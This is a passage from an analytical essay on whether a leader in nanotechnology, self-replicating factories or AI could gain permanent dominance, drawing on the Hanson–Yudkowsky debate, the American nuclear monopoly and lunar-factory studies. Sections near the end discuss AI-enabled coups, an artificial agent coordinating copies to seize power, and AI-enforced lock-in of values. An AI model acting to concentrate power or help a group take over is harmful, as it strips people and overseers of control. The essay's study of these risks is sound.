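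Hanson answered that a fully automatic factory does not have to make everything on site. Each group might automate a different part of production, such as motors or chips, and ship its output to the others.

Yudkowsky replied with a comparison to computers. Sending data costs almost nothing, and special-purpose chips do many calculations much faster than general-purpose ones. Yet the typical computer of 2008 did its hard calculations on its own processor and graphics chip instead of sending them to a distant specialist machine. He admitted that this proved nothing, but asked whether Hanson expected factories to keep trading parts only because they always had. Hanson answered that computing and manufacturing were both old enough to have adapted to their circumstances, and that nobody knew which way those circumstances would change.

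The comparison has become less favourable to Yudkowsky since then, because much heavy computing has moved to remote data centres full of specialised chips. It also covers only using computers, not making them. A laptop can calculate on its own, but making its processor takes a supply chain that includes ASML, Zeiss and thousands of other firms. Large plants might also keep their advantage. The Foresight Institute's *Limited Expensive Nanofactories* points out that a billion-dollar factory will always outproduce a million-dollar one, which will always outproduce a thousand-dollar countertop machine.

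These points are a stronger objection to a nanofactory in every home than to a takeover. A large state could build specialised plants across its own territory and ship parts between them. It would then not need other countries, even if each of its factories relied on others.

### What a lunar factory would import

A 1980 NASA summer study, published as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath 1982), considered how much its proposed 100-tonne self-copying lunar factory could make for itself.

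The team first asked whether the list of parts would ever end, since every machine added to fill a gap has parts of its own. If each part adds an average of half a new part to the list, a list of 1,000 kinds of part grows to 2,000 and stops. At an average of 0.9, it grows to 10,000, and at one or more, it never ends. The world's industry can clearly make all its own machines, but the team did not know how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

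The factory must also find every chemical element it needs in lunar soil. For each element, the study calculates

soil needed per kilogram of factory = share of the element in the factory ÷ (share in the soil × fraction recovered)

The team assumed that the factory recovers 93 per cent of each element. Iron makes up 13.2 per cent of the soil in the Moon's dark plains, so a factory that is 30 per cent iron needs about 2.4 kilograms of soil per kilogram of its own mass. Copper makes up only about 14 parts per million of the soil, so a factory that is 1 per cent copper needs about 750 kilograms.

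A factory that used the same 84 elements as American industry would have to process almost 3,000 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory to reach full closure. A simplified design with 18 elements would need 45 kilograms. But both designs would reach more than 90 per cent closure with 14 kilograms or less. Reaching the last few per cent would also add time. The study estimated that a factory able to extract all 84 elements might take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself.

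The team concluded that full closure was possible in principle, but that making 90 to 95 per cent of the factory on the Moon and importing the rest might be cheaper. Freitas and Zachary (1981) suggest microelectronic components, ball bearings and precision instruments as likely imports, because they are light but hard to make automatically.

Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, set a stricter target in *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016). He called for nearly 100 per cent closure in matter, energy and information, so that the factory makes every part of itself and every tool needed to make those parts. Microchips are among the hardest parts to make on the Moon, and Ellery has proposed using vacuum tubes instead, which are bulkier and slower but could be made in a much simpler factory. A leader could likewise become independent by accepting worse machines,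 although these might take longer to copy themselves.

A leader could also start with a system that cannot fully copy itself and have it make more of its own parts over time. In a 2013 paper, *Bootstrapping Space Industry*, Philip Metzger and colleagues estimated that as little as 12 tonnes of equipment, landed on the Moon over about 20 years, could start an industry that becomes fully self-sufficient. By then it would have 156 tonnes of equipment, or as much as 40,000 tonnes on more favourable assumptions. People on Earth would operate the equipment remotely at first. A leader taking this route would depend on supplies from Earth for most of two decades, which would give rivals plenty of time to respond.

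Nobody can yet do an equivalent calculation for nanofactories. Chris Phoenix's *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003) set out to show that a nanofactory could make duplicates and larger versions of itself, but it assumed a molecular fabricator for which no complete design existed.

### How a few imported parts limit growth

Importing 5 per cent of a machine sounds like a minor dependence, but it can stop exponential growth altogether. If imports are limited, then

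largest number of new machines per year = imports per year ÷ imported mass in each machine

Suppose that lunar factories weigh 100 tonnes each and could double in number every year, and that Earth can deliver up to 100 tonnes of parts a year. The number of factories doubles every year until doubling would take more parts than Earth can deliver, and after that it rises by the same amount every year. The table starts with one factory and assumes that nobody stockpiles parts and nothing wears out.

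| Closure | Imports per factory | Years of doubling | Factories after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 4 | 176 |
| 95% | 5 tonnes | 5 | 332 |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 7 | 1,428 |
| 99.9% | 100 kg | 10 | 11,024 |
| 100% | None | 20 | 1,048,576 |

Cutting the imported share from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent lets the number of factories keep doubling for only six more years. If Earth's deliveries grew by 10 per cent a year, the number of factories would eventually grow by about 10 per cent a year too, however quickly they could copy themselves. Replacing worn imported parts lowers the limit further. If those parts last ten years, a factory that imports 5 per cent of its mass needs half a tonne of replacements a year, so deliveries of 100 tonnes a year can support at most 200 factories.

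Freitas and Zachary calculated that a lunar factory's output could grow to about a million tonnes a year in ten years and more than 4 billion tonnes a year in 18, roughly the world's industrial output at the time. If the factory put all 4 billion tonnes into copying itself and imported 5 per cent of the mass, it would need 200 million tonnes of parts from Earth that year. To grow on that scale, it would have to make all, or very nearly all, of its own parts.

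The limit would do less to restrain the owner of a small, fast-copying machine. Suppose a 10-kilogram nanofactory needs 100 grams of imported parts, or 1 per cent of its mass. An owner with 1,000 tonnes of these parts in stock could make ten million nanofactories. That is about 23 doublings, or a little over three weeks at one doubling a day. Rivals who imposed an embargo after the leader had built up such a stock would probably be too late to affect a short race. They would have a better chance if the contest lasted for years, or if the missing part were something like an advanced chip that only a few companies could supply.

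### Self-sufficient colonies in space

Hanson was sceptical that a colony beyond Earth would have an independent economy, even though it would have its own land, minerals and sunlight. He pointed out that a self-sufficient colony under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier to build, yet hardly anyone wants to build one. Few of Earth's technologies would work in space without changes, whereas European farmers in America could use much the same methods as at home and live mostly on what they grew.

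In *Import Substitution Is a Harsh Mistress* (2021), the statistician Cosma Shalizi described how much industry such a colony would have to reproduce. Ordinary machinery relies on Earth's gravity, air, water and surroundings large enough to absorb its heat and waste. Nobody would want to run a smelter inside a small sealed habitat, for example. The colonists would therefore have to redesign almost everything and spread the cost over a small population. Their market might support only one producer in each industry, and those producers would make worse goods than Earth's because they would have little competition and little experience. Shalizi thought only a very determined government could impose such sacrifices for long enough.

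*Space colonization and the closed material economy* proposes a test on Earth. Settlers would get several hectares of the Mojave desert, where they could farm in the open air, but they would receive no fertiliser, energy or spare parts from outside. If they could not maintain a reasonable standard of living there, they could hardly expect to do so on Mars.

Much of this concerns human comfort. A colony of machines would need no farms or breathable air, and its owner might care more about how fast it grew than about the quality of its goods. But the machines would still have to make their own chips, bearings and tools in surroundings they weren't designed for, so an early lead in rockets would not by itself produce a colony that could outgrow Earth.

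### Smooth progress, steep progress and cliffs

Near the end of the argument over autarky, Yudkowsky described three forms that technological progress might take:

- **Smooth.** No group ends up dominating the others, even if none of them share their technology.
- **Steep.** If groups keep their advances to themselves, one of them pulls ahead and compounds its lead until it dominates. If they share, the best group accounts for only a small part of the total progress and cannot dominate.
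- **Cliffs.** Some advances are so large, or so hard to share, that one group may get the chance to take over even after a long period of sharing.

To illustrate the value of sharing in the steep case, suppose the best of ten groups raises its productivity by 4 per cent a year through its own research, and each of the other nine by 2 per cent. Suppose also that shared improvements add up, so full sharing raises every group's productivity by 22 per cent a year. Each group starts with a productivity of 1.

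| Arrangement | Leader after 20 years | Each other group after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody shares | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Everybody shares | 53 | 53 |
| The leader withdraws and the others go on sharing | 2.2 | 27 |
| The leader uses the others' advances and hides its own | 53 | 27 |

A leader that withdraws alone doubles its productivity in 20 years, but by then the other groups are about 12 times as productive as it is, as Hanson's argument predicts. The leader gets furthest ahead by learning from everybody else while keeping its own work secret, which does not require autarky. Yudkowsky mentioned a similar possibility under the heading of cliffs, where a group leaves a sharing agreement, follows what the others publish and builds private advantages. The others can reduce the danger if they notice in time and stop publishing.

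Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was probably a case of steep progress and AI a case of cliffs. He expected improvements in AI to speed up further improvements more than they would in nanotechnology, and he expected AI projects to differ so much that they would have trouble using one another's work. Each nanotechnology laboratory, by contrast, was working on a small piece of the problem and relied on work done elsewhere for most of its progress. That was a fair description in 2008, but the last step to complete closure might still be a cliff.

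### Whether expecting a war could start one

Hanson's main reply to talk of winner-take-all technologies was *Total Tech Wars*, a post from the 2008 debate. It argues that anybody can describe a new technology as a battle, because every new technology benefits some people more than others. If a group believes that its rivals will accept nothing short of total victory, it will refuse to share with them, put everything it has into the race and suppress disagreement at home. Its rivals then have good reason to do the same. In Hanson's view, a total war exists as soon as any substantial group believes that it does. He added that governments had wasted a great deal of money on technological races, partly because they overestimated the advantage of being first. He preferred that firms pursue profit and allow themselves to depend on one another, expecting other firms to do the same.

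Yudkowsky replied the next day in *Singletons Rule OK*, defining a winner-take-all technology as one that tends to give some group the option of becoming a singleton. Whether a technology does this is a question of fact, and a group with the option might harm nobody. He also feared a future without a singleton, in which many powerful agents would waste resources on defence and race to seize whatever was left. People could avoid that future without anyone winning a race, for instance by setting up a world constitution under majority control.

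He then asked Hanson what he would do if such a technology turned out to be real. Hanson said he would fight if he knew he was in a total war, and later added that he might well join Yudkowsky's side if he accepted Yudkowsky's assumptions. But he thought announcing a plan to take over the world would sound like a declaration of war and could provoke a serious conflict even if the plan had no chance of working.

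The two men were closer on nanotechnology than their argument suggests. Yudkowsky accepted that where progress is steep, expecting a winner-take-all contest could cause one, because the outcome then depends on whether groups share. He thought nanotechnology was probably such a case. A government that expected such a contest might stop sharing its research and start replacing its foreign suppliers, even at great expense. Its trading partners would see this and begin to do the same, and each time a country replaced a foreign supplier, the other countries would be less able to threaten it.

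## Using a temporary lead to prevent rivals from catching up

Competition can spread a technology only where rivals are free to build it. A leader could use its temporary advantage to forbid or disable every other programme. Rivals might then be unable to build the technology even if they knew exactly how, and a lead of a few years could become permanent.

The leader would not need to conquer the world in the ordinary sense. It might demand inspections everywhere and bomb only the laboratories of countries that refused. Even so, it would have to do all of the following:

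1. Know that it is ahead, and roughly how long it has.
2. Find every rival programme. If there are twenty hidden laboratories and inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of finding each one, they have only a 36 per cent chance of finding them all.
3. Overcome deterrence, by surviving or preventing whatever its rivals could do in return.
4. Be willing to act, and have subordinates who will obey.
5. Keep control after its founders have died or left office, since other people could always rediscover the technology.

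The best historical test is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Several prominent people urged it to prevent anyone else from getting them.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The American figures in this table come from declassified government records. The Soviet figures are estimates by the researchers Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
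|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |

Even these few bombs were hard to use. The historian David Rosenberg explains in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) that the bombs of the first three years were stored in pieces, and that 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. Until the end of 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry them, all from a single base in New Mexico. By mid-1950 more than 250 bombers could. When the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948, the United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but none of them could carry an atomic bomb.

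American planners did not expect the bomb to win a war by itself. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon examined a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. Assuming that every bomb hit its target, the committee expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity. But it did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing quickly into western Europe. The American armed forces had shrunk from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.6 million in 1947, so they were too small to occupy the Soviet Union or guard inspectors there.

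The United States also misjudged how long it had. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years. In 1944, his scientific colleagues Vannevar Bush and James Conant had suggested three or four years, which was about right. In July 1948, the Central Intelligence Agency gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most likely. The agency repeated both dates in a memorandum on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test.

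Groves was confident partly because he had tried to corner the supply of uranium. From 1944 the United States and Britain bought it up through a joint agency, and by the end of 1945 he believed that they controlled nearly all of the world's high-grade ore. The Soviet Union relied on poorer ore from Central Asia and on mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. It also saved time through spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory, who passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. David Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built its own bomb by 1951 or 1952 without such help. The best American security would therefore have extended the American lead by two or three years.

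### The Baruch Plan and the case for preventive war

In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its monopoly on the atomic bomb. The financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with the uranium mines. The authority would send inspectors into every country, and no government could veto its own punishment. The United States would hand over its bombs only once the system was working.

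The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with a ban and the destruction of all existing bombs first and controls later. It had been running a crash programme since August 1945, and under Baruch's scheme it would have had to stop while the Americans still had their bombs. Neither side trusted the other enough to go first, and the plan had failed by the end of the year.

Others proposed using force. Groves wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued between 1945 and 1948 that the West should press the Soviet Union to join an international authority with a monopoly on atomic weapons, and threaten war if it refused. He thought the threat would probably be enough, but was prepared for the West to carry it out. He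 later denied having held this view, then admitted it in a BBC interview in 1959.

Russell argued that a war in which only one side had atomic bombs would be terrible, but less terrible than a later war in which both did. This makes sense only if the later war is likely. Russell would have risked millions of deaths to prevent a war that has not happened in the 77 years since the Soviet test, although the two sides came close in 1962.

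President Truman's government never came close to adopting such a policy. *NSC-68*, a secret policy paper of April 1950, rejected a surprise attack because many Americans would find it repugnant, and because the Soviet Union would probably not give in and could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. When the Secretary of the Navy publicly called for a preventive war that August, the White House disowned his speech.

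During its four-year nuclear monopoly, the United States lacked both the capacity and the will to suppress the Soviet programme, so that period cannot show which mattered more. Later events offer a little evidence. In 1950 the United States had about 60 times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and Soviet bombers could hardly reach American territory. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wondered in a memorandum whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment. His administration formally ruled out preventive war the following year.

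China is an even better test of whether a country with a lead will use it to stop a rival. In 1964 China was about to explode its first nuclear bomb, and the United States had almost 30,000 warheads. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), by William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, describes how American officials studied air strikes, sabotage and joint action with the Soviet Union. That September President Johnson's advisers decided that they would rather let China test than attack it without provocation. They doubted that an attack would do more than delay the programme, and some thought that a few Chinese bombs would change little. The United States could easily have destroyed the plants it knew about, but its leaders did not think the result was worth a war.

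All of this evidence comes from one democratic country that felt fairly safe for most of the period, so it does not show what Stalin would have done with a four-year monopoly.

### Why only nine states have the bomb

A leader that cannot keep its monopoly may still be able to limit the number of rivals. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. In 2026, nine countries have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. About thirty states have explored the option, and South Africa built six bombs but later dismantled them.

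The main technical obstacle to building a nuclear bomb is getting highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Making either takes large plants, which inspectors can look for, and special equipment, which suppliers can refuse to sell. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the countries that had them would eventually disarm. Many could also rely on the United States or the Soviet Union for protection. When South Korea and Taiwan began moving towards a bomb in the 1970s, the United States got them to stop by threatening to withdraw its support.

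Governments have seldom used force to stop rivals from catching up, and the results have been mixed. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack turned a hesitant Iraqi programme into a larger, secret one. Israel also destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria did not replace it. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. Months later, international inspectors still could not account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

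Nuclear non-proliferation has worked much better against weak and middling states than against strong ones. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States did, and by 1964 five powers had nuclear weapons. Even a country as poor as North Korea managed a test in 2006, despite decades of pressure. A leader hoping for a decisive advantage gains little by stopping 180 countries from acquiring a technology if the two or three strongest still acquire it.

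In chapter 12 of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler gave two reasons why similar controls would work less well for nanotechnology. First, nuclear weapons require certain isotopes of rare metals, so governments can define what they are banning, whereas ordinary biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small, useful steps with no natural place to stop. Second, reactors and missiles are fairly large, while dangerous replicators would be microscopic. The first reason is strong, but the second applies mainly to mature nanotechnology. The earliest nanofactories would probably need specialised laboratories, rare tool molecules and expert staff, so a leader that wanted to control the technology would have its best opportunity then, before anyone could hide a complete factory in a basement.

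### A few years to decide

In his paper on nanotechnology and international security, Gubrud expected several powers to get the technology at about the same time because he thought the cost of getting it early rises steeply. A country in a hurry, he reasoned, has to pay for work that researchers elsewhere would soon have done anyway. He gave no formula, but if finishing one year sooner doubled the cost, a country that spent eight times as much as its nearest rival would finish three years ahead. To finish ten years ahead, it would have to spend about a thousand times as much.

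If costs follow this pattern, even countries that cannot afford a Manhattan Project would not be far behind. A country that put all its resources into the race and won would have, in Gubrud's words, "at most a few years" to decide whether to impose a world order that prevented competitors from emerging. He thought even that lead was unlikely, because doubts about the technology would keep budgets small until the technology started making money, and by then several countries would have an industry.

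Nobody has measured how steep this cost curve is, and the estimate assumes that research stays open and international, as it was in 1997. If laboratories stopped publishing, a follower would have to repeat more of the leader's work. Still, the estimate is reasonable, because the gap between the first two nuclear powers was also roughly a few years.

Unlike the United States, which was short of weapons, a leader with self-replicating machines would probably have enough, but it would still face other countries' nuclear missiles. Gubrud described how advanced nanotechnology might eventually counter them. Machines could dig deep shelters for a whole population within days, and factories could make interceptors in almost any number. Devices as small as insects could enter another country and quietly disable its weapons. He thought a nation with a large enough lead could disarm all its rivals,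 perhaps with few casualties.

The followers could respond by building nuclear weapons, which requires no new technology. Countries have built about 125,000 nuclear warheads since 1945, and Gubrud estimated that a state such as China or India could have tens of thousands of its own within a decade. But he assumed a lead of a few years, so the followers would have to start building before the breakthrough. They might well do so if they saw it coming.

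### If the leader waits

Gubrud thought it would also be dangerous for the leader to do nothing. In one scenario published by the Foresight Institute to illustrate this danger, Japan builds the first device for assembling molecules and keeps its methods secret, but this hardly delays anyone else. A French laboratory soon succeeds using a different principle, and the United States follows a year later. The powers are formally allies, and none is especially hostile. But their strategists keep finding ways for whoever is ahead to disarm everyone else safely, and they find no defence that could be ready in time. The scenario breaks off with negotiators and weapon designers racing each other.

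Gubrud attributes this instability to the average distance between opposing forces, which shrinks as each side fills the oceans and near-Earth space with small weapons. Attacks then take less time. An attacker can order all its weapons in advance to strike at the same moment, while the defender can only pass a warning from one weapon to the next, at the speed of light or slower. The advantage of striking first therefore grows as the weapons become more crowded.

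Gubrud compared this with the thirteen years between the first Soviet nuclear test and the Cuban missile crisis, when American war plans relied on a massive first strike if war seemed unavoidable. That period ended without a nuclear war, but he did not think the situation had been safe. Soviet forces in Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons, and by his account their commander had standing orders to use them if the Americans attacked.

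A leader who accepts this analysis has a motive that Truman lacked. If parity is likely to end in a war that destroys everyone, suppressing rivals can seem like the cautious choice. This argument has the same weakness as Russell's, since a guess about the future is used to justify a certain wrong now. Gubrud preferred an integrated international security system built up by agreement. He thought arms control was more practical than it looks, because the greatest danger would be the quantity of weapons, and inspectors could check that nobody was producing them on a vast scale. But he warned that countries that kept threatening one another would abandon such an agreement in a crisis.

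### Drexler's leading force

Drexler looked for a way to use a lead without conquering anyone. He called whoever developed assemblers first the "leading force", and hoped it would be a group of cooperating democracies. He rejected suppression by force because the leader would have to occupy hostile nuclear-armed powers and then monitor the whole world continuously. He did not expect a balance of power to be stable either, because with fast replicators a country might not survive being a day behind.

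He planned to use the lead to gain time. The leading force would give the world "limited assemblers", which could make houses, computers and medicine but not weapons or unlimited copies of themselves. Scientists would use sealed, thumb-sized laboratories that destroyed their contents if anyone tried to open them. If people could have almost anything they wanted, fewer would try to develop their own assemblers. The leading force might also destroy its records of how it made the first assemblers, so that others could not use the same method.

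Drexler said these were delaying tactics. He thought only totalitarian policing of the whole world could stop independent development for good, and that this would be about as dangerous as the technology. The leading force should therefore use the time it gained to build "active shields", automated defences that would find and destroy dangerous replicators much as white blood cells attack bacteria. If automated engineers worked a million times faster than people, they could do a million years of human design work during a one-year lead.

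That figure is too generous, because designers also have to build and test things, and thinking a million times faster does not speed up physical tests by the same factor. A more basic difficulty is that Drexler wanted the democracies to reassure other governments by leaving them in control of their own territory, yet he also expected the leading force to use its strength to make sure that no opponent caught up if the outcome of an arms race was in doubt. His shields depend on preventing large rivals from building assemblers freely, so that they would have to defeat only what somebody could gather in secret, and not the resources of half a continent.

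Suppose a hostile government openly starts its own assembler programme at home. If the leading force stops the programme, it breaks its promise to respect other countries' territory. If it does not, its shields may one day face an enemy they were not designed for. Drexler's plan is more humane than conquest, but the leading force would still have to decide whether to suppress rivals.

### One controlled programme for everyone

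Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, who founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, proposed something similar, with tighter control over the machines. In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (2003), they argued that a second project to develop molecular manufacturing would be much easier and much more dangerous than the first. They therefore argued that whoever had the first nanofactory should make it widely available, so that nobody else had a strong reason to build another.

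The proposed factory would be about the size of a microwave oven and would need permission from a central controller before making anything. It would build only designs that carried a valid cryptographic signature, and it would disable itself permanently if someone cut the connection. Inventors could still design new products from blocks a thousand atoms wide, which are small enough for almost any product but too large for the chemistry that a new nanofactory would need. Owners could copy the factory, since each copy would have the same restrictions.

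Restricted factories would let the economic benefits spread while one authority kept control of the underlying technology. But Phoenix and Treder acknowledged that one person who defeated the restrictions could make an unrestricted factory and distribute copies. The American proposals of 1946 also suggested a technical safeguard, "denaturing" nuclear fuel so that civilian reactors could use it but bomb makers could not. Scientists soon conceded that this would only slow down a determined government.

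The larger problem is persuading the strongest countries to join. A government that could build its own nanofactory would have to trust whoever held the central controller, just as Stalin would have had to trust the international authority Baruch proposed. There might also be too little time. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology said in *CRN issues call for global administration of MNT* that an international administration must exist before the technology does, and an article on Nanotechnology Now likewise called for a control strategy to be ready before the technology arrived. Treder thought that setting up such an administration could take as long as twenty years, several times the lead that Gubrud allowed.

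Phoenix and Treder knew that this solution could go wrong. Their conference abstract *Small Machines, Big Choices* lists oppressive world government among the main dangers of molecular manufacturing, along with an arms race that leads to global war. A controller that can block the production of weapons can also block that of printing presses.

### Whether a future leader would act

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discussed the American nuclear monopoly because it seems to show that a country can have a great advantage and not use it to stop rivals from catching up. He thought the leader in a future technology might behave differently. Although his main subject was machine intelligence, several of his reasons would apply to any very powerful technology.

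The harm and risk involved in conquest matter most. An attempt at world conquest in 1947 would have killed enormous numbers of people with no certainty of success. Bostrom imagined a country so far ahead that it could disarm every other nation at the press of a button, without hurting anyone or doing much damage. That country would be far more tempted than Truman was. If it intended to set up a fair world government, Bostrom was not sure there would even be a convincing moral objection.

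One reply is that the leader would not know whether the button worked. It could not rehearse disarming several nuclear powers, and if it missed one submarine, it might lose several cities. The case of China suggests another reply. American leaders turned down an attack that would have done them relatively little harm, because they did not think the Chinese bomb mattered enough. Expecting little harm makes a leader more likely to suppress its rivals only if it also believes that a great deal is at stake. Talk of winner-take-all technology might convince it of that, as Hanson feared.

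Bostrom's second reason is that people and states do not try to maximise a single quantity. A state will not usually risk all of its territory for a one-in-ten chance of a tenfold expansion. People also follow rules, settle for good enough results and act as they think their office requires. An artificial agent might have none of these habits. This difference matters for Bostrom's subject but not for a nanofactory, because the owner would still be a government, a company or a person, with ordinary human caution.

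His third reason concerns cooperation within the leading group. Suppose 60 people in a group of 100 seize power from the rest. Nothing then stops 35 of the 60 from turning on the other 25, and 20 of the 35 from turning on the other 15. Since anyone might be the next victim, all 100 have some reason to defend the existing rules. An artificial intelligence could avoid this problem by acting as a single agent or as many copies with the same goals.

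Automation might weaken this safeguard even when people remain in charge. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. If machines did their work, a small group could seize power without persuading many others. A nanofactory would not replace soldiers by itself, but it could equip a robotic army, so nanotechnology and automation together would remove more obstacles than either would alone. The paper does not treat such coups as inevitable, and it recommends that AI developers and governments set up rules and audits beforehand so that no individual can secretly command the systems.

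Bostrom's argument shows that American restraint is weak evidence about what a leader with much better tools would do, but not that such a leader would probably act. Of the conditions listed at the start, nanofactories would help most with deterrence and the shortage of weapons. They might also help the leader find rivals through cheap surveillance, but the leader would still have to decide quickly and without knowing exactly how far ahead it was.

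### How long control could last

A leader that suppressed its rivals would have to keep suppressing them. If control had a 1 per cent chance of breaking down each year, through a coup, a hidden laboratory or a loss of interest, it would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, the yearly risk would have to be below about 0.07 per cent, which no government in history has come close to achieving.

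The economist Bryan Caplan considered what might make such a government possible in his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). Totalitarian regimes have usually softened or collapsed because less committed people took over after a committed leader died, and because their subjects and officials could see that other countries were doing better. Longer lives and better surveillance would reduce the risk from changes of leadership, and a single world government would leave no other countries for comparison.

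Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. He raised the estimate to 25 per cent if the number of independent countries fell to one, and lowered it to 0.1 per cent if the number did not fall. These are guesses, but the 250-fold difference between the last two shows how much he relied on competition between governments to prevent this outcome. A leader that suppressed its rivals, even with good intentions, would remove the safeguard he considered most important.

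More recent writers put more weight on artificial intelligence. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that machines as capable as people could preserve a detailed set of values or rules almost indefinitely. Digital systems can store many identical copies of their instructions and correct errors by comparing them, so a founder's wishes need not fade with each generation. If such systems also did the work of soldiers, judges and officials, an institution could keep enforcing those wishes long after its founder died.

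The philosopher William MacAskill developed the point in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), in response to the objection that the effects of present choices will eventually fade, as those of most past choices have. He described several events that could have lasting effects and could happen within the lifetimes of people now living or their children, including institutions enforced by advanced AI, a global concentration of power and the widespread settlement of space. A ruling group would only need to hold on until one of these developments made its position hard to reverse, rather than stay stable forever by its own efforts.

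Lasting control may be technically possible, but the argument does not show that anybody could set it up. A founder would have to get the instructions right the first time, even for unforeseen situations, and rivals would have every reason to interfere before the system was complete. Success would also depend largely on keeping everybody within reach. Gubrud thought that people who tried to claim an empire in space would only provoke a war that followed them there. If he was wrong and some escaped, they could build whatever the authorities on Earth had forbidden.

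## Outgrowing everyone else with the resources of the solar system

A leader might not have to suppress its rivals. If its economy grew faster than theirs for long enough, it could end up with nearly all of the world's output even while they kept growing. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the paper on AI-enabled coups, examined this route in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI. He assumes that AI and robots can do both mental and physical work, and asks whether the country that leads in them could become dominant without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He describes his answers as speculative and tentative.

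### Growth that feeds on itself

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. While two countries grow at the same rate, the ratio of their outputs stays the same. More output does not quickly produce more workers, which is one reason growth has not kept speeding up. If machines do the work, a country can spend its output on more labour, which produces more output, and its growth rate starts to rise. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much, and if they are right, this argument fails.

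A simple equation describes this kind of growth:

dY/dt = aY^(1+φ)

The growth rate is aY^φ, where Y is output, a sets the overall speed, and φ measures how strongly the growth rate depends on output. If φ is zero, large and small economies grow at the same rate. If φ is above zero, the larger of two separate economies grows faster, so its share of their combined output rises towards 100%.

Davidson's charts use φ = 1, which gives Y = Y₀ ÷ (1 − aY₀t), where Y₀ is initial output. The table applies this formula to a leader with 60 units of output and a follower with 40, who share nothing. The leader grows by 3 per cent a year at first, and the follower by 2 per cent.

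| Years from the start | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 17 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 25 | 240 | 80 | 75% |
| 31 | 960 | 107 | 90% |
| 33 | 11,760 | 119 | 99% |

The follower is three times as rich as it was, but it now produces about 1 per cent of the total. Soon after the last row, the equation gives the leader infinite output, so physical limits must slow its growth before then. Whether the leader reaches 90 per cent first depends heavily on φ. The leader must expand 16-fold if φ is 1, about 79-fold if it is 0.5, and about 55 million-fold if it is 0.1. People use about 20 terawatts of energy today, and about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. If energy use rose in step with output, that sunlight could easily power a 16-fold expansion, but a 55 million-fold expansion would need thousands of times as much.

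If every new technology spreads immediately, each country's growth rate depends on the combined output of both, so they grow equally fast and the split stays at 60 to 40 forever.

Davidson also puts the argument in terms of time, which amounts to applying the head-start formula to whole economies. A country with 50 per cent more output than another (the same 60/40 split) is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3 per cent. If both follow the same accelerating path, it stays 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader's output is 128 times the other's.

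### Trading blocs and the 50 per cent threshold

The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it tried to grow alone while everyone else traded and shared technology, their combined economy would be larger and would outgrow it. Davidson therefore concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest on its own.

Davidson thinks that the leader in AI might outgrow everyone else. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. A similar eightfold rise relative to everyone else would take the United States to a little over 70 per cent, or China to about two-thirds. The comparison is weak, because an eightfold rise is much easier from 1 per cent than from 25, and Britain took four centuries over it. Britain's share has since fallen back to about 3 per cent as other countries industrialised, as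 the diffusion argument would predict. A bloc is a more plausible candidate, since by Davidson's figures the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce just over half of the world's output.

No country makes everything it needs, so breaking off trade would be expensive. Davidson imagines that output everywhere might fall to a third of its previous level. But a leader that produced more than half of the world's output before the break would still do so afterwards, and if its economy was doubling every few months, it would soon make up the loss. He thinks the leader is more likely to replace its suppliers one at a time than to break off trade suddenly. That assumes it can replace them all, including those providing the last few per cent of supplies that would limit a lunar factory.

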